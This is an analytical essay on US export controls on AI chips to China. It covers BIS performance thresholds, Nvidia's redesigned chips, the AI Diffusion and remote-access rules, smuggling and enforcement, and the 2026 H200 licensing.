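*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two great powers that trade with each other and compete for influence over other countries. American chip sales to China earn profits, but Chinese companies use the chips to build AI products that they sell around the world. A country that can buy good Chinese AI has less to fear from losing access to American technology, so the United States can demand less from it. Limiting chip sales to China makes Chinese AI a weaker alternative.

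In this model, a great power gains most from restricting its rival when other countries can easily substitute one power's products for the other's. If other countries use the two powers' products for separate purposes, each power does better by accommodating the other and concentrating on profit. An earlier model by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024) implies that control is more valuable in sectors that supply many other industries. General-purpose inputs often have the largest sales for harmless uses, so a product that is a poor candidate for control on military grounds may look like a good one under these models.

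Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024), in *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, examined Sullivan's claim that "robust, durable, and comprehensive" controls could become "a new strategic asset". They asked when making foreign chip factories less productive would raise US national income. If the damage is partial, foreign factories remain the cheapest source of most chips, and Americans pay more for them. If the damage is severe enough, production moves to the United States, which raises American wages relative to foreign ones and makes other imports more affordable. For semiconductors, they found that partial damage lowers US real income and comprehensive damage raises it.

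This is an argument for thorough controls, which usually require long lists of tools, parts and software because a factory can often work around the loss of one machine. But the study only weakly supports controls on China in particular. The foreign country in its model is the rest of the world, and the United States imports 57 per cent of its chips. Liu and colleagues put China's share of the world chip market at 22 per cent, so crippling Chinese factories alone might do only the partial damage that makes Americans poorer. The model also leaves out retaliation, and in it large improvements in foreign productivity would raise US income too.

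Neither group tried to measure the military benefit of a control, but the models explain why officials who want the largest possible lead keep adding products that a military test would leave out. Officials who restricted a product only to gain bargaining power or income would have to rely on the foreign policy clause of the 2018 Act.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS draws its line for AI chips with two measurements, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP has to allow for the fact that chips calculate with numbers of different lengths. A chip can usually process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so its raw speed depends on which length the manufacturer quotes. BIS removes most of this effect by multiplying speed by bit length:

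TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the largest number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. If the answer differs between bit lengths, the highest one applies.

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can perform 156 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit numbers it performs 312 trillion, which also gives a TPP of 2 × 312 × 8 = 4,992. The H100, its successor, performs about 494.5 trillion at 16 bits, for a TPP of 15,824. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 74 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368.

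Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. BIS counts only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 / 826, or about 6.0. The H100 and the H20 each have an area of 814 square millimetres, and their densities are 19.4 and 2.9. The H20 is the same size as the H100 because Nvidia used the same design and disabled much of it.

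### The October 2022 line and the chips that fitted under it

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if its processing score, on an early version of TPP, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included the speed condition because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links leave the chips idle while data moves between them.

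Nvidia quickly designed around the second condition. The A800 had the same TPP as the A100, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, but its links ran at 400 instead of 900. The slower links did not reduce either chip's own calculating speed for AI work. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Over the 2022 line? | Over the 2023 line? |
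|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The redesigned chips could still be used to train advanced AI models, which was the use that worried BIS. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said it trained its December 2024 V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and it wrote software to compensate for the chips' slower links. The A800 and H800 also let Nvidia keep Chinese revenue for about a year, so the redesign reduced both the control's economic cost and its effectiveness.

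### The October 2023 revision and gaming chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on link speed, which put the A800 and H800 over the line. It also added performance density, to stop sellers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The thresholds for data-centre chips became:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
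|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

Suppose a company cut the A100's design in half and sold two chips, each with a TPP of 2,496 and half the area. Each would be far below the 4,800 threshold but would still need a licence, because its density would still be 6.0. If the company cut the design into quarters, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and would not need one. BIS accepted that gap, perhaps because a buyer would have to connect four times as many chips and would lose performance.

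The lower two rows create an intermediate zone in which the seller must notify BIS before shipping, and BIS can then allow the sale or require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC’s Access* later extended the notice requirement to computers and other products that contain such chips. The H20 falls just outside this zone because its TPP is 2,368 and its density is 2.9. A chip with a TPP below 2,400 needs a density of at least 3.2 to fall within it.

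BIS exempted chips that the seller does not design or market for data centres, provided their TPP is below 4,800, because the density test would otherwise have caught many gaming chips. Nvidia's RTX 4080, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 3,100 and a density of about 8, higher than the A100's. Without the exemption, sellers would have needed a licence to ship it to Chinese gamers.

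The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, had a TPP of about 5,300 and remained controlled, though the rule allowed an exception for exporters who gave advance notice. Nvidia then made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

Unlike a purely technical threshold, the gaming exemption depends partly on the seller's intent. The law firm Baker McKenzie described the new TPP definition as giving "clear, objective criteria". The exemption's phrase "designed or marketed" is less clear, because a laboratory can run AI models on a gaming card however it is marketed. BIS limited that risk with the 4,800 ceiling and accepted the remaining risk to avoid restricting a consumer market.

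### A sharp line or a wide margin

Export controls can cover only the products that clearly worry officials, or they can set the threshold well below that level so that a seller cannot avoid them by slightly changing a product.

A fixed technical threshold spares ordinary products, and sellers can check whether a product falls below it by reading a number on a data sheet. This matters most to small exporters without legal departments. Chipmakers can redesign their products to comply, but the control keeps some of its benefit because a compliant chip is usually worse than the original. The H20, for example, has about a seventh of the H100's total processing performance. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times, though recently proposed changes would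 shrink it to 3.54 times. A gap of 23.6 times suggests that a fixed threshold can leave legal chips far behind, at least in calculating speed, but the threshold needs updating as ordinary chips improve.

The strongest reason for a wide margin is that chip designers can adjust their products faster than officials can rewrite rules. Nvidia met the 2022 threshold by changing the links between chips, and BIS took a year to close the gap. Designers can also improve features the rule doesn't measure. Neither TPP nor performance density counts memory speed, and the H20 has faster memory than the original H100. Faster memory helps with inference (running a finished model), which Triolo says officials came to see as more important after they had set the 2023 thresholds. Sellers also lose money when a threshold changes after they have designed chips to meet it, so a company might prefer a lower threshold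 that stays the same.

The cost of a wide margin depends on the sales it adds. Suppose that lowering a threshold covers another $4 billion of sales, $400 million of them to worrying users. The extension loses $9 of harmless sales for every dollar of sales it denies to worrying users, even if the original control lost only $1.50. Officials who look only at the average for the whole control would miss this difference. The margin can still be worth its cost if it protects the original control by stopping worrying users from moving to a nearly identical product.

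The October 2023 rule combines the two approaches. Its notice requirement lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cover chips just below the main threshold without stopping every sale, and its gaming exemption excludes the products most likely to be harmless. This makes the rule more complex, since an exporter now has to know a chip's TPP, silicon area and intended market. BIS acknowledged in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that calibrated controls "tend to be more complex than broader controls".

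A sharp threshold works best when a seller cannot cheaply modify a product to fall on the other side of it. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, fit this description. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it cannot turn one into an older type of machine with a minor adjustment. A threshold based on a single feature works poorly for AI chips, because a designer can disable part of a chip or slow its links at little cost. For these chips, a threshold needs either a margin or several measurements that together cover what buyers value. This gives some support to the Bucy report's preference for controlling production equipment, but restricting a machine also stops factories from making ordinary chips, so an assessment of the control has to include those lost harmless sales.

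## Which countries, customers and uses should need a licence?

A performance threshold determines which chips BIS controls, but a controlled chip can still reach a Chinese company through a country where the seller needs no licence. A buyer there can ship the chip on to China, or a data centre can keep it and rent its computing time to Chinese customers. The United States has written two rules to close these routes. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence for almost every country, with exceptions for trusted buyers. A rule in effect since 19 November 2026 requires a licence where a data centre sells a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, and adds licence requirements for a few countries.

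### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The rule would have required exporters to get a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any foreign country, and a similar requirement covered the weights of some advanced AI models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date.

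BIS sorted countries into three groups. Companies based in the United States or 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could still buy chips for use in those countries without applying for a licence. Arms-embargoed countries, including China, stayed under a presumption of denial. The middle group was all other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and Brazil. Buyers there could get chips by three routes, each with a cap. The last column divides each cap by the H100's TPP of 15,824.

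| Route for a buyer in the middle group | Cap in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Licensed sales to the whole country | 790 million for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Approved data-centre operator based in the middle group | 5.06 billion by the end of 2027 | 320,000 |

BIS would have presumed approval for licence applications until a country reached its cap and refused them afterwards. Large American cloud companies could apply for a worldwide approval that required them to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power in the top group and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country.

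BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* presents these exceptions as a way to ease exports to users who raise no security concern. Supporters argued that a worldwide licence requirement would stop smugglers from moving to a neighbouring country when BIS tightened controls on one. They also argued that the caps would keep the largest AI training centres in the United States and allied countries, and that the approved status would give foreign operators a reason to adopt American security standards. Anthropic, the AI developer, supported the rule but asked BIS to lower the licence-free limit for the middle group. Under the 1,700-chip limit, ten shell companies could have bought 17,000 H100s in a year without applying for a licence.

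Nvidia and the software company Oracle argued that the rule would let competitors take over foreign markets. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the government had rushed out such a large change days before a new president took office. Microsoft warned in February 2025 that customers in the middle group would doubt their future supply of American chips and turn to China. The European Commission complained that the rule divided the EU by putting 17 of its 27 member states in the middle group.

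Microsoft's warning depends on whether China could supply those customers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most would stay in China. If he was right, few middle-group countries could have switched quickly. A government planning data centres for the next decade might still have started looking for another supplier.

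When the Trump administration decided in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Because BIS never enforced the rule, claims about its costs and benefits are predictions.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad and the May 2026 guidance

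BIS announced in 2025 that it would replace the Diffusion Rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which unexpectedly put an older licence requirement in doubt. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. The Diffusion Rule moved that requirement to a different section of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed too (Holland & Knight, 2026).

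BIS said in guidance at the end of May 2026 that the requirement had applied all along. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore needs a licence even if neither it nor its parent is on the Entity List. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) traces the opening to the non-enforcement announcement a year earlier. However, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports that BIS did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

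Exporters who assumed the requirement still applied lost orders that less cautious sellers may have filled. BIS could have avoided this by listing, in May 2025, the parts of the Diffusion Rule that it would still enforce.

### The limit on remote computing

The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule and removed its country groups and caps. In their place, BIS requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips.

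The limit in H100s is:

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) rounds this to 750. With Nvidia's later B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, a data centre would reach the limit at about 330 chips. As chips improve, the limit therefore allows fewer of them but the same total computing power.

A Chinese company renting a cluster just under the limit could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, but more slowly. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 H800s, which add up to 32.4 million TPP, or 2.7 times the limit. It reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run, which is 57 days on those chips. The same run would take about five months on 758 chips, just under the limit. This estimate leaves out the experiments that precede a final run.

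Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips across several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share work as one system. A company could still rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated operators. Training a single large model would then be much harder, because the chips would have to exchange data between sites, but running finished models would be less affected. Lawyers describe the count differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the computing power supplied to "a" restricted company, while Morrison Foerster refer to companies in the plural. If the plural reading is right, ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would together require a licence.

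A smaller data centre can also need a licence. BIS now maintains that its older control on chips "for" a Chinese company already covered any data centre where such a company is the exclusive or primary user, meaning it uses more than half of the computing power. The table applies both tests to a data centre in Sweden with one Chinese customer.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to the Chinese customer | Licence needed? |
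|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | No: 7.9 million TPP, and 5 per cent of the total |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes: 15.8 million TPP |
| 800 | 500 | Yes, on BIS's reading: more than half of the total |

According to Holland & Knight, BIS also counts indirect use, including computing power rented to a non-Chinese customer that trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. If a German software firm used 1,000 rented H100s to train a model for a Chinese carmaker, the data centre's chip supplier could need a licence. The supplier is unlikely to know about the carmaker unless it asks the data centre, which would have to ask the software firm.

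The exception for commercial recommender systems covers only those that do nothing except rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. They must not create text, images, video or software, or contain a model that does. A Chinese video platform that adds an AI-written summary to its recommendations could lose the exception. Katten also found that the rule is inconsistent. The operative text exempts these systems, but BIS's introduction says that operators serving them will need a licence after 90 days.

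Data centres that already exceeded the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions". BIS reviews these applications case by case. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained which factors it will weigh, or what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no answer by the deadline.

Companies had three days' warning because BIS released the rule on 16 November under a power to skip advance notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS is taking comments until January 2027, but the costs have already begun. A long notice period would have weakened the rule, though, because Chinese AI companies were already trying to reserve computing capacity abroad before it came out, according to a Reuters report cited in *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing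 who can log in* (The Tech Portal, 2026).

### Five more countries and the United Arab Emirates

The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The Legal 500 estimates that it raises the number of countries with such a requirement from about 40 to about 45.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Hindustan Times (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*) that the four Southeast Asian countries had been hubs for chips bound for China or rented by Chinese AI companies. He called Brazil "the outlier" and suggested that its looser rules on disclosing who controls a company might explain its inclusion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule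 gives no country-by-country evidence of the diversion risk it cites. Without that evidence, the five governments cannot tell what they must change to come off the list.

The exemption for buyers with an American parent company lets Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep expanding in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor applies for licences. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, told CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that the losers would include telecoms companies, research institutes and government AI projects that want to own their chips. Customers who rent from an American cloud company would be less affected. The exemption reduces the cost to American firms and their customers, but shifts part of it to local companies that have done nothing wrong. Some of these orders may go to the American cloud companies instead.

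Hendrichs expects delays of months for new projects, and he said lenders had put some Malaysian data-centre deals on hold even before the rule came out. A licence that arrives six months late can cost an operator more than the application, because the operator still has to pay interest on a half-empty building.

BIS's July 2026 changes to its country groups gave the United Arab Emirates a third arrangement. Most advanced chips sent there need a licence, but BIS presumes approval, and sales need no licence if BIS has already approved the recipient and every end user. Singapore may want something similar. Its ministries said they had talked to American officials about "trusted access" for local companies, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *SUA iau măsuri pentru a bloca accesul de la distanță al Chinei*.

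BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export-control status among the possible consequences. Malaysia's trade minister said the week before the rule came out that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule.

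The earliest cost estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. By early December it had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports. The total may include both intended losses, such as a cancelled contract with a Chinese AI company, and collateral ones, such as a delayed contract with a Thai bank. Some delayed business will return once BIS grants licences.

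### Chip designers outside allied countries

The November rule also changes who can have an advanced chip made. BIS issued a separate rule in January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), because a designer might order AI chips from a foreign factory on behalf of a forbidden customer. The January rule requires factories to presume that any advanced logic chip is an AI chip for data centres. A factory can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer, the designer qualifies as "authorized", or the factory or a packaging company vouches for certain features of the finished chip.

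The November rule removes some of the ways to vouch for a chip when its designer, or the designer's parent company, is in one of the five newly controlled countries or certain others. The National Law Review (2026) concludes that these designers will generally have to be approved or authorized. A Malaysian company that designs a phone processor could therefore be presumed to be making an AI chip.

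Designers in countries such as Israel need prior approval to avoid the new licence requirement for chips that really are powerful enough to be controlled, because only designers based in certain allied countries or Taiwan can become authorized. BIS could reduce this burden by deciding applications for approved status quickly, without changing the rule.

### Which rule is narrower in practice?

The November rule is narrower for most countries but stricter for small buyers in a few. The table compares buyers who have no Chinese customers.

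| Buyer and order | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| German cloud company in Germany, 5,000 H100s | No licence | No licence |
| Polish cloud company in Poland, 5,000 H100s | Licence within the national cap, or approved status | No licence |
| American cloud company in Malaysia, 5,000 H100s | Licence within the national cap, or approved status | No licence, but monthly reports |
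| Malaysian cloud company in Malaysia, 5,000 H100s | Licence within the national cap, or approved status | Licence, with no cap |
| Malaysian cloud company in Malaysia, 1,000 H100s | No licence | Licence |

The Polish company gains most from the change, while the small Malaysian buyer loses because the November rule has no general allowance for small orders in the five countries. Adding one would spare universities and start-ups, but it would bring back the shell-company problem unless BIS counted orders from companies with the same owner together.

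The table leaves out the cost of checking customers, which the November rule imposes even where no licence is needed. Suppliers have good reason to check thoroughly, because BIS's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Katten advises operators to screen owners, obtain statements about how customers will use the computers, write audit and termination rights into contracts, and track the computing power of each customer group. It also advises lenders to check borrowers for export-control risk.

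These checks cost small buyers proportionally more. If checking one data centre cost $20,000 and an H100 cost $30,000, the check would add less than 0.1 per cent to the price of 1,000 chips, but more than 8 per cent to the price of a single server with eight chips. A supplier may decide that the small order is not worth the trouble. It may also prefer data centres with no Chinese customers, even permitted ones, much as sellers in the New York Fed study withdrew from unlisted Chinese buyers.

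A shared approval system could spread that cost, since one review of an operator would serve all its suppliers. The Diffusion Rule included such a system for data centres, and the November rule abolished it. BIS still has an older approval programme for trusted foreign buyers that it could build on.

Targeting by use also makes controls somewhat harder to enforce. A country requirement lets officials examine a sale before the chips leave, whatever the buyer says about its customers. A use requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and a front company can hide its Chinese owner from both the supplier and BIS. The five-country list is partly a remedy for this weakness in the places where officials think hidden customers are most common.

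### Smuggling and BIS's capacity to enforce

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis now estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. That is roughly a million H100s if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. On the same assumption, the middle estimate for 2024 is about 0.2 gigawatts. The two figures cover different periods and may count different chips, so they do not show how fast smuggling has grown.

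Criminal cases give lower bounds on the scale of chip smuggling. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes allegations that intermediaries smuggled $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers from Super Micro, a California server maker, to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and is under criminal investigation. It denies diverting chips to China.

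The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, long before the November rule, and asked Nvidia for its sales records, according to a government timeline in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to the company by June 2025. Investigators inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive, and the criminal investigation that began that year was still open in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of acting late. A licence requirement for Singapore would have let BIS review Megaspeed's purchases before delivery, though BIS would still have had to spot the problem.

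BIS has few people for this work. Its 2025 budget was about $191 million for all the goods it controls, and one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of licence applications were stuck at the agency. The November rule adds applications from five countries, from data centres with Chinese customers and from chip designers. Unless BIS gets more staff, honest applicants will wait longer or officials will check each application less closely.

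BIS also has to enforce a rule that, according to its own announcement (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen. The rule may also face a legal challenge. Fedasiuk says that in the mid-2000s the Commerce Department's lawyers concluded that the department had no power to license computing services. The November rule attaches its requirement to the chips, which BIS clearly can control, and reaches the service through the use of the chips. The House has passed a bill that would explicitly extend export controls to remote access.

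### Cheaper ways to check

In May 2025, BIS published a list of eleven warning signs of diversion. They include customers who began ordering advanced chips only after the controls started in October 2022, and commercial quantities ordered for delivery to a home address (WorldECR, 2025). The list costs little to apply, but smugglers can also use it to avoid detection.

Power records offer another check. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a data centre with 10,000 H100s in steady use should draw about 14 megawatts. An operator that imported 10,000 chips but draws only 3 megawatts may have left most of them idle or may no longer have them, so an inspector would have good reason to visit. Malaysia plans to collect both import and power figures, which would make this comparison possible.

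Some proposals would have the chip itself report its location. A trusted computer sends the chip a question, and the chip answers with a secret digital key that other chips cannot copy. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so half the time taken for the round trip sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

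A chip that answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away. Slow networks can make a nearby chip look distant, so a late answer is only a reason to investigate further. A smuggler could defeat the test by extracting the chip's cryptographic key.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks on advanced chips. SIA (2026) opposes it, calling the mechanisms "untested" and "potentially infeasible" and warning that they could undermine foreign trust in American chips. BIS could meet part of that objection by making the checks voluntary, offering faster licences to buyers who accept them and keeping the ordinary process for those who don't.

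Location checks could replace some inspections for smuggled hardware, but they cannot detect remote access, because a chip in Johor reports the same location whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai. To control remote access, BIS still needs to know who the customers are. It could reduce repeated checks by publishing a standard customer questionnaire and letting all of a data centre's suppliers rely on one independent audit.

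## Should China be sold the chips just behind the best?

Smuggling and remote access matter most when Chinese companies cannot buy good AI chips openly. Since December 2025, the US government has let some of them buy chips that are a generation or two behind Nvidia's newest. Supporters expect these sales to earn money for American companies and keep Chinese developers dependent on American products. Opponents think the sales relieve China's shortage of computing power. The Chinese government has blocked most of the purchases, which neither supporters nor opponents had expected.

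### From the H20 to the H200

The US government began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 on 9 April 2025, which caused the company's write-down. In mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. In August it agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from AI chips sold in China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* credits the deal to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The deal's legal basis was doubtful because the Constitution bans export taxes and the 2018 Act bars the government from charging for licence applications.

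Sales did not recover after the reversal. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s, but the Chinese government told companies to stop buying them, citing security concerns. Nvidia halted production, and unfinished chips sat at an American packaging company, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the licence requirement began.

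On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to China, and its rival AMD the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee (JD Supra). He said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. BIS put the licensing part into effect on 15 January 2026.

### The terms of the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The 2023 thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth. The figures below come from the manufacturers' specifications.

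| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS set the TPP limit just above the MI325X's TPP. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20 and the same TPP as the H100, which BIS had barred from China since 2022.

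An exporter also has to make nine certifications. The table groups the main ones and adds the tariff, which the government imposed separately.

| Term | What it requires | Cost or risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| American supply | The sale must not delay any US order for advanced chips or take factory capacity from US buyers | Shortages for American customers |
| Volume limit | Computing power sent to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received in the same chip | Shortages for American customers, and the size of China's gain |
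| Laboratory test | An independent US laboratory must check samples from every shipment | Sellers shipping a faster chip than the licence describes |
| Customer checks | The buyer must screen its users, secure the building and name its remote users in China and seven other places | Diversion to military users |
| Tariff | The importer pays 25 per cent when the chips enter the United States | None of the side costs; it raises money for the government |

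The supply terms address a problem caused by allowing exports rather than restricting them. While chips are scarce, selling one in Shenzhen may make a buyer in Ohio wait. BIS can compare shipment figures, but it will struggle to verify what a factory would otherwise have made with the same capacity.

The volume limit counts all US shipments of the chip since its launch:

maximum exports to China = 0.5 × shipments to US customers

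If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to American customers by the time it applied, it could send China up to one million. A chip designed only for China, as the H800 was, would have a limit of zero because it would have no American sales. The rule therefore discourages the redesigns that kept Nvidia in the Chinese market after 2022. It also favours older products, because their American sales have had longer to accumulate.

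Some of the terms add collateral costs. BIS expected the rule to bring 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That is hard to believe, because each application must describe the buyer's security, list its remote users and document American supply. BIS did not analyse the effect on small firms, because the law does not require that analysis for such rules.

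The easier, case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. H200s are made in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on their way to China to qualify. BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, so Tencent can get case-by-case review for a data centre in Shenzhen but not for one in Malaysia.

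The detour also makes the 25 per cent charge possible, since the government can tax the chips as imports. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the rule. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, so it falls mainly on chips passing through America. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make, sells for $30,000 and is valued by customs at its selling price. If Nvidia paid the $7,500 tariff itself, its profit would fall from $20,000 to $12,500.

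Routing the chips through the United States may also have put off the Chinese government. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* links Chinese officials' fear of hidden vulnerabilities to that route. If that fear was sincere, this way of collecting the fee reduced the sales the fee depended on.

### How many chips arrived

No official count of deliveries exists, and the available figures measure different things.

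The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of BIS's licensing records on 19 November 2026. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the records show approvals for 879,868 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had requested. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If all the approved chips had been H200s, Nvidia would have needed about 1.76 million American shipments to stay within the volume limit.

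Deliveries were far lower, and Reuters had found none by May. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first known deliveries to ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and to Tencent came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run the chips.

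| Date in 2026 | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| To May | Nvidia and AMD chips with a US licence | 879,868 |
| July | Total that the Chinese government might allow in, by one press report | Under 200,000 |
| Quarter to 25 October | Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China | $2.4 billion |
| Early November | H200s obtained by each of several large internet companies | About 10,000 |
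| Early November | H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |

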